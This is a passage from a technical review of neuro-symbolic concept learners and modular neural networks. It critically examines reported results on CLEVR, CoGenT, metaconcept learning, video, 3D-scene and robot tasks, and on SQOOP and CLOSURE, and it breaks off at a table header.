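On CoGenT, ordinary training on the first condition made the concept learner classify shapes by their colour, as the scene parser of Yi and colleagues had done. Mao and colleagues solved this by freezing attribute operators they had already trained, so that only the concept embeddings and the parser learned from the first condition. The system then scored 98.8% on the first condition and 98.9% on the swapped colours.

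These scores don't show that the concept learner can learn the right operators from CoGenT's restricted data, because its operators were pretrained and frozen. A shape operator that ignores colour places red and blue cylinders close together, so an embedding of "cylinder" learned from red ones also works for blue ones. The difficult part of CoGenT is learning such an operator when colour and shape are correlated. Mao and colleagues do not specify the pretraining data. If it included all the pairings, the system had already been trained on the combinations that the test is meant to withhold. The scores do show that separate spaces for colour and shape allow new combinations once the operators are right.

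For the purple test, Mao and colleagues trained on images without purple objects, then fine-tuned on 100 images that each had at least one. On new images with purple objects, the concept learner scored 93.9%, 4.6 points above the system of Johnson and colleagues and 6.1 above Transparency by Design. All the systems used a parser trained on the full dataset, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and the test concerns only the visual side of learning a new word. But questions about an image with a purple object can be about other things. A system could answer many of them without knowing the colour, so the 93.9% does not measure how accurately the concept learner recognises purple.

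Mao and colleagues used a different purple test in 2022. They kept purple objects in the pictures but removed 90% of the training questions that contained the word "purple", leaving only very short ones. The concept learner scored 98.0% and MAC 97.1%. Both types of system apparently have little difficulty with a familiar sentence that contains one rarely seen word.

### Larger scenes and longer questions

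Mao and colleagues also trained the systems on scenes with fewer than six objects and programs of depth less than five, then tested them on harder combinations.

| Test condition | Concept learner | Transparency by Design | Inferring and Executing Programs | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scenes, short questions | 98.9% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Small scenes, all questions | 98.9% | 94.5% | 92.1% | – |
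| All scenes, short questions | 98.7% | 94.3% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| All scenes, all questions | 98.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | – |

The test excluded questions that required counting more than six objects, because the other systems cannot count sets of arbitrary size. This made the test easier for those systems, but they still lost accuracy, while the concept learner did not.

In the original experiment, every system that uses explicit programs had a parser trained on the full dataset, so the long questions were new to the executor and the concepts but not to the parser. A 2025 overview by Mao and colleagues described the result as direct generalization to more complex scenes and questions, which is fair for scenes but leaves out this important condition for questions. The test shows that fixed operations remain reliable in long programs, while trained modules become less reliable even when they receive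 programs from a parser trained on such questions.

The 2022 experiments also tested the parser, which Mao and colleagues had the concept learner acquire from the restricted training questions. The "right of" test keeps only a tenth of the training questions that contain "right", all of them short. The "count" test does the same for counting questions, so a system that has learned to count all the red objects in a scene has to count only those to the right of a cube at test time. In the depth test, training questions involve at most one intermediate object and test questions involve two.

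| System | "Right of" | "Count" | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 90.9% | 54.9% | 77.4% |
| Transparency by Design | 49.9% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Neural-Symbolic VQA | 99.8% | 81.8% | 50.5% |
| Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | 99.0% | 18.9% | 81.6% |
| Grammar-based system (G2L2) | 98.6% | 96.8% | 98.5% |

The concept learner's score on the "count" test is the lowest in the table, far below that of MAC, which does not use programs. The concept learner was trained on counting in short questions and on relations in other kinds of questions, but it could not combine the two. The executor would have handled the combination if it had received the right program. The parser is an ordinary neural network that compresses the whole question into one vector before it writes the program, and there is no guarantee that this vector will be usable for a longer counting question. If the parser chooses the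 wrong outermost operation, the program may return a colour when the question asks for a number, which could explain the low score.

The grammar-based system supports this diagnosis because it uses almost the same executor with a different parser. It learns an entry for each word, consisting of a small program and a rule for which neighbouring phrases the word can combine with. "Shiny", for example, takes a phrase for a set of objects on its right and filters that set. A word that can apply to "red objects" can then also apply to "red objects right of the cube", since both phrases stand for sets. The system needs no list of concept words. Each word starts with ten candidate entries, and training favours those that lead to right answers. However, the system assumes that every word has only one meaning, and the test questions were chosen to fit that assumption.

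These results show that the concept learner generalizes more narrowly than one might infer from the 98.8%. Its structure helped with new scenes and with long programs that a capable parser had already produced, but understanding new kinds of sentences depended on the parser, which had much less structure.

### Beyond CLEVR

The learned concepts can also serve other tasks. Mao and colleagues wrote a second set of operations for matching pictures to captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder", and trained a new parser without retraining perception. The system scored 97.0%, compared with 68.9% for a standard network without programs. This is a good test of whether the concepts transfer, but the language is easy because all the captions had the same form.

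In computer-generated scenes from the game Minecraft, the concept learner scored 93.3%, while Yi and colleagues' system scored 87.7% even though it was trained with labelled scenes and programs. Objects in these scenes often hide one another, and Mao and colleagues think this led to inaccurate bounding boxes, which gave the other system wrong training labels. The concept learner needed two new hand-written operations for these scenes, one to find the closest or most extreme object and one to check whether an object belongs to a set.

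Mao and colleagues also ran a harder test on photographs from VQS, a subset of the VQA dataset limited to questions that people could link to particular regions of the picture. They trained on 63,509 images and had each system choose among 18 possible answers. The concept learner used a ready-made grammatical parser to extract the programs and concepts, much as the first module network did, instead of learning to parse. Its concept embeddings started from word vectors learned from text, and its object detector was trained on a collection of labelled photographs.

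Even with this help, the concept learner showed no advantage in accuracy. Mao and colleagues report 44.3%, compared with 46.2% for MAC and 43.9% for a simple network that scores each combination of picture, question and answer without any reasoning steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the errors came from parsing or perception. The concept learner did produce programs that people could inspect, but its large gains on CLEVR did not carry over to ordinary pictures and questions.

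## Later concept learners for relations between concepts, video, 3D scenes and robots

The original concept learner could learn to recognise red things but could not answer questions about the concept itself, such as whether red and green describe the same property. Han, Mao and colleagues (2019) added such questions in *Visual Concept-Metaconcept Learning*, where they call relations between concepts metaconcepts. Other researchers applied the original combination of programs and learned concepts to video, 3D scenes and robot arms.

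### Concepts as regions of a space

The original learner has a separate space for each attribute. Han and colleagues instead put all objects and concepts into one space. Each has a vector x, which defines a half-space,

V(x) = {y : (y − x) · x > 0}.

A concept's half-space is everything beyond a flat boundary that passes through the tip of its vector x, at right angles to x. The concept's probability is the share of a standard normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, that falls inside the half-space. A longer vector puts the boundary farther from the origin, which lowers the probability. For example, a length of 1.15 gives about 12.5%, which would suit a colour that one object in eight has.

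The overlap of two half-spaces gives the joint probability Pr(a, b), and dividing it by Pr(a) gives Pr(b | a). To decide whether an object is red, the system calculates Pr(red | object), the share of the object's half-space that lies inside the half-space for red.

A metaconcept is a small neural network, called an operator, that scores a relation between two concepts. It does not receive their vectors. It receives only three numbers: the log-odds of Pr(a | b), the log-odds of Pr(b | a), and

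ln [Pr(a, b) / (Pr(a) · Pr(b))],

which is zero if the concepts are independent. The table shows why these numbers might be enough. It gives ideal values for a world with eight equally common colours and three equally common shapes. The last row is for Sterna, a genus of terns, and assumes for illustration that it has four equally common species that together make up 2% of all pictures.

| Concepts a and b | Relation | Pr(a given b) | Pr(b given a) | Log ratio |
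|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube, block | synonyms | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| red, green | same property | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| red, cube | different properties | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sterna, Arctic tern | b is a kind of a | 1 | 0.25 | 3.9 |

Half-spaces can only approximate the second row for most colours, because two flat boundaries cross unless they are parallel. The half-spaces can still overlap far less than they would by chance.

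The system learns from two types of question. "Is there any red cube?" comes with a picture and works as in the original learner. "Do red and green describe the same property of objects?" has no picture, and its program is

MetaVerify(red, green, same_kind).

Both programs use the same vectors for red and green, so a wrong answer to either question changes them. If the only purple things in the training pictures are cubes, "purple" could mean the colour or the shape, judging from the pictures alone. If the system also learns that purple and red describe the same property, training moves the vector for purple towards one that overlaps with red as little as green does, which fits the colour rather than the shape.

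Han and colleagues gave their model a trained parser and a trained object detector and, for one set of photographs, the true boxes around the objects. The model learned only the object features, the concepts and the metaconcept operators from the questions.

### Metaconcepts as an aid to learning concepts

Han and colleagues compared their system with MAC and with the original concept learner, to which they added metaconcept operators. All the systems trained on both types of question. The test questions were about pictures, and guessing would get about 50% of them right.

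| Test | MAC | Concept learner with operators | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen synonyms, CLEVR | 68.7% | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Unseen synonyms, photographs | 49.5% | 49.3% | 50.5% |
| New colours of cube, 200 examples | 94.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| New colours of cube, 20 examples | 79.7% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| Bird groups, 5 images each | 70.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

In the synonym test on CLEVR, three of the 22 concept words never appeared in a training question about a picture. The system learned only their synonyms, for example that a block is the same as a cube. It still recognised blocks well, so knowledge can pass from one concept to another through a metaconcept such as synonymy.

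The system failed the same test on photographs from GQA, a dataset of questions about real images. It scored 50.5%, which is no better than guessing, although Han and colleagues count this as better than the other systems. The system got 83.1% on its training photographs and 52.3% on new ones of the same kind. It had barely learned to recognise familiar concepts in new photographs, so it had little knowledge to apply to their synonyms.

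The third and fourth rows come from a version of CoGenT that adds a few images with the test colours to the training set. The system and the original concept learner with operators both did well. Both had the metaconcept questions, so their scores don't show how much those questions helped.

Han and colleagues did make that comparison for the birds. Without the metaconcept questions, their own system's score fell by 1.7 points, the concept learner's by 0.4, and MAC's by 10.4, from 70.8% to 60.4%. The extra questions therefore helped MAC, which has no explicit concepts, the most, possibly because the other two had already learned most of what they could from the pictures.

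Metaconcept questions helped more when there were fewer questions about pictures. In a test of picking out an object from a description, they raised accuracy from 51.6% to 59.7% with 1,000 questions about pictures, but only from 73.8% to 74.9% with 10,000.

### Metaconcepts for unseen pairs

The second set of experiments tested the opposite direction. For each metaconcept, Han and colleagues showed the system pictures of some concepts but never asked about their relations during training. The system might learn from pictures that "child" and "kid" apply to the same people, and then have to decide whether the words are synonyms.

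| Relation | Best text-only system | Concept learner with operators | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, CLEVR | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Same property, CLEVR | 80.1% | 92.3% | 99.3% |
| Synonym, photographs | 83.1% | 81.2% | 91.1% |
| Same property, photographs | 68.2% | 66.8% | 69.1% |
| Kind of, birds | 75.6% | 80.1% | 94.8% |
| Part of, birds | 80.1% | 97.7% | 92.5% |

The text-only systems include BERT, a language model from 2018 that Han and colleagues did not train further. Pictures clearly helped with most of the relations, but for "same property" in photographs the lead over BERT is less than a point, well within the variation between runs. Each object in CLEVR has only one colour, while a real object can be both wooden and brown, or red in one place and white in another.

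The concept learner did better on "part of", possibly because its operators receive the full concept vectors instead of three overlap scores. A wing is part of a bird, but the two concepts need not overlap the way a species overlaps with its genus.

### What a person can read in a metaconcept

A metaconcept is a meta-representation in the looser sense, since it represents how two other representations are related. A person can read the program MetaVerify(red, green, same_kind), inspect the three overlap scores, and ask about pairs that no training question mentioned. They can also check whether the answers are consistent, for example whether swapping "red" and "green" changes the answer.

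The rule for turning the scores into an answer is hidden in the operator's weights. The operator has only three inputs, so someone could run it on a grid of values and map where its answer changes. But the map wouldn't explain why two concepts overlap as they do, because that depends on the concept vectors, which are no more readable than before.

The operator also relies only on the pattern of overlap usually found between concepts that share a property. It has no representation of colour as the property that red and green share. If aeroplanes and sofas never coincide in the training pictures, their scores may look just like those for red and green. The three inputs to "same_kind" therefore can't establish that two concepts are of the same kind.

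### A general definition of a concept

A 2025 article by Mao and colleagues presents the original learner and its successors as examples of one approach, in which each concept has parameters, a program and neural networks or vectors. This definition covers relations and actions as well as properties such as "orange". For example, the relation "left of" has two objects, x and y, as parameters, and its program compares a representation of the pair with a learned vector.

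The program for an action such as "put left of" is longer. It has a precondition, holding(x); a postcondition, left-of(x, y); and a controller, a trained network that produces the robot's commands. Because the postcondition reuses the relation "left of", a robot could in principle use the same concept to answer questions and to check whether its action succeeded.

Each part has a type, such as object, event or action, that determines what it can combine with. For "put the orange object left of the bottle", the system would combine orange(x), bottle(y) and put-left-of(x, y). The systems for video, 3D scenes and robots follow this general plan but store concepts differently.

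### Physical and causal questions about video

CLEVRER is a dataset of computer-generated videos in which simple objects move and collide, with questions about what happened, what caused an event, what will happen next, and what would have happened without one of the objects. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Dynamic Concept Learner to answer these questions.

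A concept is again a learned vector, but the system compares it with different features depending on the type of concept. For "blue", it uses the object's average appearance across the video. For "moving", it uses the sequence of the object's positions. For "collision", it uses features of a pair of objects. The score is a shifted and scaled cosine similarity, much as in the original learner's test for "red".

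To answer questions about the future, a second network predicts where each object will go and what it will look like. The system pastes the predicted objects into new frames and applies the collision concept it learned from real frames to detect collisions in them. For a question about what would happen without the red block, it removes the block from the network's input and predicts the motion again.

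The system learns its concepts and trains its prediction network without labels for colours or collisions, but Chen and colleagues supply a pretrained object detector, the operations, and 1,000 annotated programs for training the parser. They compare the system with NS-DR, which adds a learned physics model to Yi and colleagues' labelled-scene approach and trains on labels for attributes and events.

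| Type of question | MAC | NS-DR | Dynamic Concept Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 85.6% | 88.1% | 90.7% |
| Why it happened | 12.5% | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| What happens next | 16.5% | 68.7% | 82.0% |
| What would have happened | 13.7% | 42.4% | 46.5% |

In the last three rows, the system gets credit for a question only if it judges every answer option correctly. The Dynamic Concept Learner had less supervision than NS-DR and did better, but it got more than half of the "what would have happened" questions wrong. Adding the missing labels raised its score on those questions by only 0.4 points, so recognising objects and events was not the main difficulty. Chen and colleagues call for better long-range prediction of motion.

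They also trained the system on 393 real videos of block towers. On 100 other videos, its average accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 87.7% for MAC. It recognised the new concept "falling" with 91.8% accuracy.

Programs may not be necessary for this kind of reasoning. In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), Ding, Hill and colleagues report that a more general neural network beat specialised modular systems in three domains. Their network uses learned object vectors, attention, and training to predict how scenes change, and they found that it needed all three. The Dynamic Concept Learner also has object vectors and learned prediction, so these may account for much of its success. Chen and colleagues do not include Ding's network in their comparison.

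### Objects and viewpoints in 3D scenes

In a 3D scene, "right of the shelf" can be ambiguous because it depends on where the speaker stands. *NS3D* (Hsu, Mao and Wu, 2023) addresses this with relations among three objects. The system receives a room as a set of separate objects, each a cloud of coloured points, and must find the one a sentence describes.

A concept here is a small network instead of a vector. Each category, such as "shelf", has its own network for scoring single objects, and each relation has one for scoring pairs or triples. For a relation among three objects, the score for object i is

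min(tᵢ, Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ qₖ · R(i, j, k)),

where tᵢ is the object's score for the category requested, pⱼ and qₖ are the weights on the two reference objects, and R is the learned score for the relation. If a sentence asks for the door to the right of a shelf, as seen by someone facing that shelf, the shelf fills both roles. It is the thing the door is to the right of, and it also fixes the viewpoint.

Hsu and colleagues trained these networks with labels for object categories and for the object each sentence refers to. They supplied the list of operations and rooms already divided into objects, and used a language model as the parser.

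On sentences that depend on viewpoint, NS3D found the right object 62.0% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the best earlier system. Its score fell to 56.2% when Hsu and colleagues removed the second reference object, so the three-object relations helped. Over all sentences, NS3D scored 62.7%. BUTD-DETR, which doesn't use programs, scored 67.0%, but it had fewer categories to tell apart.

The modular design also let Hsu and colleagues locate the main source of error. When they replaced the system's category decisions with the correct ones, overall accuracy rose to 96.9%. The system had learned the relations well but often mistook one kind of furniture for another.

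### Instructions for robots

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Programmatically Grounded, Compositionally Generalizable Robotic Manipulation*, translate instructions into programs for a simulated robot arm. "Pack the blue hexagon in the orange box" becomes

do(goal(filter(filter(hexagon), blue), filter(filter(box), orange), in), pack).

The ProgramPort system takes its visual concepts from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images to match images with text. The system uses CLIP's vector for "blue" to make a map of the blue parts of the scene, then combines it with the map for "hexagon" by taking the smaller value at each position, as the original concept learner does for each object. CLIP stays frozen, and only the networks that choose where to pick up and place things learn from demonstrations.

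Wang and colleagues wrote the parser's dictionary by hand. If an instruction contains an unknown word, as in "pack the daxy shape into the box", the parser infers from the grammar that "daxy" is probably a property and adds filter(daxy) to the program.

The table compares ProgramPort with CLIPort, which also starts from CLIP but trains vision and action together. Each new task combines concepts that had appeared separately during training. The scores, out of 100, measure how much of the task the robot completed after training on 1,000 demonstrations. Each score is the better of two results, one from training on a single task and the other from training on many.

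| New task | CLIPort | ProgramPort |
|---|---|---|
| Pack a shape into a box of a given colour | 24.0 | 76.3 |
| Pack a shape into a box in a given place | 13.7 | 67.1 |
| Separate piles by location | 43.8 | 72.4 |
| Push a shape into a coloured square | 7.6 | 40.2 |

ProgramPort and CLIPort started with the same visual knowledge, so the large gap between them is good evidence for keeping vision and action apart. But vision remained ProgramPort's weak point. When packing shapes it hadn't trained on, it scored 63.0 with its own maps and 98.0 with perfect ones. CLIPort still did better at aligning a rope, a task whose instructions use words such as "front" and "back" that CLIP handles poorly.

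In *Learning Neuro-symbolic Programs for Language Guided Robot Manipulation*, Namasivayam, Singh and colleagues (2022) train a system on instructions paired with scenes from before and after the robot acts, without a pretrained source of visual concepts. The system represents colours, shapes and relations as vectors, as in the original learner. A network takes an action concept as input and predicts where the moved object should end up. The researchers train the parser with REINFORCE and use a ready-made planner to move the arm.

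They mainly compared their system with a module-network baseline that attends to objects without running a symbolic program. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true final positions of the moved objects, where 1 is perfect. On instructions involving relations between objects, their system scored 0.64 and the baseline 0.31 when both received the true object boxes. With automatically detected boxes, the scores were 0.24 and 0.20, so most of the advantage depended on perfect object detection.

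Neither system stores actions in the way the 2025 definition suggests, with preconditions and postconditions built from other concepts. In Namasivayam and colleagues' system, for example, "move right" and the relation "right" are separate concepts, and nothing requires them to be consistent.

The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists two ways other than programs to help robots handle new combinations: collecting demonstrations that cover more of them, and dividing the control network into parts. *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) describes a real robot arm that combines existing skills without training a new action policy for each task. The arm succeeded with 93.0% of objects in a sorting task and in 76.7% of attempts to flip a package. These results are evidence for reusing skills on real hardware, but not for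 concept learning in particular.

### The four claimed advantages

Mao and colleagues claim that neuro-symbolic concepts offer data efficiency, compositional generalization, continual learning and zero-shot transfer. The evidence they cite is strongest for the first two.

The main example given of these learners' data efficiency is the original learner's result with a tenth of CLEVR's data. The 3D results are more useful because they come from scans of real rooms. With 987 training sentences, 1.5% of the total, NS3D scored 52.0%, while no competitor reached 28%. With 10% of the data it still led BUTD-DETR by 60.0% to 52.8%, but BUTD-DETR was ahead with all the data, so NS3D's structure helped most when examples were scarce.

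The article also argues that a system could learn "orange" from images and "push" from robot demonstrations, so that neither concept needs data from the other source. ProgramPort does something similar. It needs few demonstrations, but only because CLIP had already learned from an enormous collection of images.

To test compositional generalization, Hsu and colleagues trained NS3D on the most common 5% of combinations such as "chair closest to door" and evaluated it on the rest. It scored 59.9%, against 44.0% for BUTD-DETR. This result and the ProgramPort results together are good evidence that separately learned concepts can work in new combinations.

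This is weaker evidence that these systems can learn to understand new kinds of sentence, since NS3D's parser is a language model and ProgramPort's uses a hand-written dictionary. Namasivayam and colleagues' system is a better test because its parser learned from the task. After training on instructions with one or two steps, it handled up to seven steps with what they call considerable accuracy, though it was given a list that identified the concept words in advance.

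**Continual learning.** *FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) represents each concept as a box in a high-dimensional space and each object as a tiny box, close to a point. An object is red if its box lies inside the box for red. To learn a new word, the system reads a sentence such as "the object left of the yellow cube is red", runs a program to find that object, and infers a box for "red" that contains the object.

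Many boxes can fit a single example, so FALCON also uses sentences about how concepts are related. If a white-eyed vireo is a kind of vireo, its box should lie inside the larger box for vireos. This applies the metaconcepts of Han and colleagues. A network trained on other concepts proposes several boxes, and the system keeps the one that best fits the examples.

Mei and colleagues report that FALCON learns new concepts more accurately than earlier methods for learning from few examples. But it only adds concepts. If the box for an early concept is wrong, the boxes for later concepts that depend on it may be wrong too. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that revising or withdrawing old concepts is still unsolved, and this is a large part of what continual learning would require outside a controlled test.

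In these papers, "zero-shot transfer" means that the learned concepts work on a new task without further training, though other parts of the system may need it. Chen and colleagues used their video concepts to locate objects from descriptions with 91.9% accuracy, against 34.4% for an existing method, but they first trained a new parser on descriptions of that kind. Hsu and colleagues adapted NS3D from finding objects to answering questions by adding ten example programs and some new hand-written operations. It scored 68%, compared with 16% for an untrained version, on only 50 questions that they had written themselves.

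The evidence for transfer between domains is weaker. According to the 2025 article, the system of Namasivayam and colleagues directly transfers visual concepts from the image-based concept learner to a robot, but their own paper describes a system that learns visual and action concepts together from the robot's scenes. ProgramPort does transfer visual knowledge from images to a robot, but that knowledge comes from CLIP. Mao and colleagues themselves write that researchers have built the systems for images, video, 3D scenes and robots "in isolation, with limited shared knowledge among them", and they leave a shared library of concepts to future work.

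## When modular networks handle new combinations

NS3D and ProgramPort handled new combinations better than the models they were compared with, but each differed from those models in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much the modular structure contributed. In 2018, Bahdanau and colleagues isolated one part of that structure, the connections between modules. They changed only these connections and measured how well each network answered questions about new pairs of familiar objects.

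### The SQOOP test

The SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs) dataset is deliberately simple. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains five characters in random positions, drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits. Each question names two different characters and one of four relations (left of, right of, above or below), as in "Is there an A left of a B?" This gives 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions, all with yes-or-no answers. The network receives only the two characters and the relation, so it has no grammar to learn.

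Training covers only some of the pairs. For each left-hand character, the generator picks k right-hand partners at random and makes questions with those partners in all four relations. With k = 1, A might be the left-hand character only in questions that pair it with B. The network then trains on 36 × 4 = 144 questions and has to answer the other 4,896 at test time. Every training set has a million examples regardless of k, which gives about 7,000 images per question at k = 1, so a shortage of images cannot explain a failure.

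The images also rule out some easy guesses, so the network has to find both characters and compare their positions. Both characters are always present, even when the answer is no. If A is not left of B, something else is still to the left of B and something else to the right of A.

But a small k allows another shortcut. If A always comes with B, a network can treat "A with B" as a single item and never learn the two characters separately. This works for every training question that starts with A but doesn't help with "A left of C".

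### Trees and chains

Each modular network in the experiment has three modules, one for each word X, R and Y. All three have the same design, with room for two inputs, and the word determines how the module behaves. In the tree layout, the modules for the two characters each receive the image, and the relation module receives both of their outputs:

R(X(image), Y(image)).

In the chain layout, each module receives the output of the one before it:

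R(Y(X(image))).

At k = 1, the tree solved the test almost perfectly, while the chain did barely better than guessing. MAC got 13.7% of the answers wrong and FiLM 34.7%. The chain could learthe task, since it had little trouble when training covered all 5,040 questions, but it still failed badly at k = 18. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the answers of five chains trained at k = 1 agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict. Sending the image to every module in the chain, not just the first, raised its accuracy to about the level of MAC and FiLM.

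The tree helps because it separates finding each character from judging the relation. The module for B receives only the image, so its output does not depend on whether the other character is A or C, or on whether B comes first or second in the question. Being unaffected by order matters at k = 1 because, with random partners, about a third of the characters are expected never to come second in a training question. The relation module can compare two positions without any information about which characters occupy them.

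In the chain, the module for B takes the output of another character's module as input. At k = 1, it has been trained on input from only one such module on average, so in the question "C left of B" it probably receives C's output for the first time. It must also pass on C's location in a form that the relation module can use, and training does not prepare it to do this for characters whose modules it has never followed.

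MAC's error rate averaged 13.7% but varied widely between runs. In 3 of 15 runs it was only about 0.5%, and in these runs one of MAC's cells attended strongly to the first character and another to the second. MAC can therefore learn to divide the work roughly as the tree does, without modules, but it usually doesn't. Doubling its width lowered the average error rate to 4.6%, although the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. FiLM's error rate was about 30% in every run.

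### Learning the layout or the words

The successful tree depended on people choosing how to connect the modules and which word to give each one. Bahdanau and colleagues then used training to set one of these choices while they kept the other fixed.

For the layout, the network had only two options, and a trainable number p for the probability of the tree. Its answer was an average of the two:

Pr(yes) = p · Pr(yes | tree) + (1 − p) · Pr(yes | chain).

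This changes smoothly with p, so the network could learn by gradient descent without REINFORCE. The researchers tried two module designs. In the residual design, taken from Johnson and colleagues' generic modules, the word determines all of the module's weights. In the find design, adapted from Hu and colleagues, all words share most of the weights.

| Module | Starting p | Error, k = 1 | Final p, k = 1 | Error, k = 18 | Final p, k = 18 |
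|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 31.9% | 0.08 | 4.0% | 0.59 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.02 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.94 | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.9 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

The outcome depended mainly on the tree layout's starting probability. With residual modules, k = 1 and a starting probability of 10%, training did not make the tree layout more likely, and the error stayed at 31.9%. Bahdanau and colleagues add that even 10% is generous, because a harder task would have an enormous number of possible layouts and the right one would start with a far lower probability.

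The formula suggests why training doesn't find the tree. If the tree gives the correct answer a probability of a and the chain gives it b, the slope of the log-probability with respect to p is

(a − b) / (p · a + (1 − p) · b).

When both layouts answer the training questions equally well, a equals b and the slope is zero. With only 144 questions to learn, the chain can do about as well as the tree on the training set, so training does little to favor the tree, no matter how much better the tree would do on new pairs. The more probable layout also has more influence on how the modules learn, which probably helps it stay ahead. At k = 18 there are 2,592 training questions, so the chain has more pairs to fit, which may be why the tree won more often.

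Residual modules that started with a 0.5 probability of using the tree layout got only 1.6% of answers wrong, though they never settled on a layout. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two layouts separately, the tree answered about 99% of questions correctly and the chain about 60%. If the tree gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the chain gives it 0.01, then with p = 0.56 the average is 0.56 × 0.99 + 0.44 × 0.01 ≈ 0.56, which is just enough for the network to answer correctly. The network was accurate because the better layout had slightly more weight than the worse one, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that it had learned the right structure.

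In the other experiment, the tree was fixed and each module learned its own mixture of the three words. The average error was 27.2% at k = 1, 2.8% at k = 2 and 0.2% at k = 18. The figure for k = 2 comes from nine nearly perfect runs and one with an error of 26%. To see what separated good runs from bad ones, the researchers measured how cleanly the two lower modules divided the characters between them:

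κ = min over w in {X, Y} of [ max over modules m in {1, 2} of α(m, w) / (1 − α(m, R)) ].

Here α(m, w) is the weight that module m gives to word w, and the division excludes the relation word, R. Suppose module 1 gives X, Y and R weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and module 2 gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Without R, module 1 splits its attention 0.75 to 0.25 and module 2 splits it evenly. The highest share for X is 0.75 and the highest for Y is 0.5, so κ is the smaller of these, 0.5. It would be 1 if each module attended to a different character, and 0 if both gave the same character no weight.

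At k = 1, low error went with high κ. This makes sense because when A's only partner is B, a blend of the two words identifies the pair as well as the separate words do, but a blend of A and C is new to the network. At k = 2, several networks did well even with κ at about 0.6. One extra partner per character was thus enough for learned word weights to work in most runs, whereas MAC succeeded in only one of ten runs at k = 2.

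SQOOP is still hard for small networks that have to find their own structure. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, tested SyncNet, which assigns regions of the image to separate modules and learns which modules should exchange information. It scored 72.9% at k = 1 and 96.3% at k = 4, the best results among the systems they trained. They left out neural module networks because those need hand-supplied structure. They also did not include MAC, whose average in the 2018 experiment corresponds to 86.3% at k = 1. When they made SyncNet's modules share one set of weights, its score at k = 1 fell to 67.0%. Giving each module its own weights may have helped, but the shared version also had fewer weights in total, which could account for some of the loss.

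### How finely to divide the work

Even with the right layout, someone has to decide what each module handles. A network could have separate modules for red and blue, one module for all colours, or one for everything. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) compared these options at three stages: the image encoder, which turns pixels into features; the modules in the layout; and the classifier, which turns the last module's output into an answer. Most earlier module networks used a single image encoder for all questions. Every network in the study received the correct layout, so layout errors could not affect the comparison.

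Their main dataset, VQA-MNIST, uses handwritten digits in five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness. With ten digits, this gives 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 450 combinations. The test images contain combinations that don't appear in the training images, so a network might have to recognise the colour of a green 7 after training on red 7s and green 3s. The questions ask about one attribute of a digit, compare the attributes of two digits, or ask where one digit is relative to another.

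The networks that did best on new combinations had a separate image encoder for each group of related tasks, such as one for colours and one for sizes. Networks that shared all their parts across tasks did worst, and those with separate parts for every value, such as red, came in between. The gaps between designs reached about 15 points. Dividing only the image encoder worked better than dividing both later stages, and dividing only the classifier gave no benefit. All the designs scored close to 100% on familiar combinations, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these differences.

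A likely reason is that an encoder trained only on colour questions does not need to keep information about which digit is in the image. The concept learner's attribute operators separate colour from shape for a similar purpose. D'Amario and colleagues also trained on ten times as many images with the same combinations, but accuracy on new combinations did not improve.

They also made a harder version of SQOOP in which each image contains only the two characters in the question, and each character appears with only one other during training. The tree layout no longer solved the task.

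| System | Five characters per image | Two characters per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, separate weights for each word | 99.96% | 88.5% |
| Tree, shared weights | 99.8% | 84% |
| MAC | 84% | 66% |
| FiLM | 70% | 77% |

The layout was correct in both versions, so the loss must come from what the modules learned. If D appears only with G, training never requires the module for D to distinguish D from anything else, and the module may confuse D with O at test time. A tree gives each module a separate task, but the training images still determine how well the module learns it.

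D'Amario and colleagues then applied their main finding to CoGenT, the CLEVR test with new pairings of colour and shape. They replaced the single image encoder in Vector-NMN, a module network, with eight, one for each group of tasks. Accuracy on the new pairings rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on familiar pairings fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. On questions about an object's shape, accuracy rose from 40% to 52%, which is still poor for a choice among three shapes. The separate encoders reduced the network's tendency to judge shape by colour, but much of it remained.

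### New arrangements of familiar phrases

In SQOOP and CoGenT, the program for a test question has a familiar form, and only the combination of words or objects is new. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tests new forms of question. CLEVR often identifies an object by matching it to another, as in "the cube that is the same size as the brown cube", but it uses such phrases only in certain places and never, for example, joins them to another phrase with "or". *CLOSURE* puts them in seven new places, with 3,600 test questions for each. One question asks for a count of everything that is either a cube or a cylinder matching the red object in size. The images are of the usual kind, and every word and operation appeared in training.

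The table compares four systems that all score about 98% or more on CLEVR. The two module columns show results with the correct program supplied at test time. The "feature-block modules" are Johnson and colleagues' generic modules, and the "vector modules" are Vector-NMN, a new design that D'Amario and colleagues later modified.

| New position of the matching phrase | MAC | Neural-Symbolic VQA | Feature-block modules | Vector modules |
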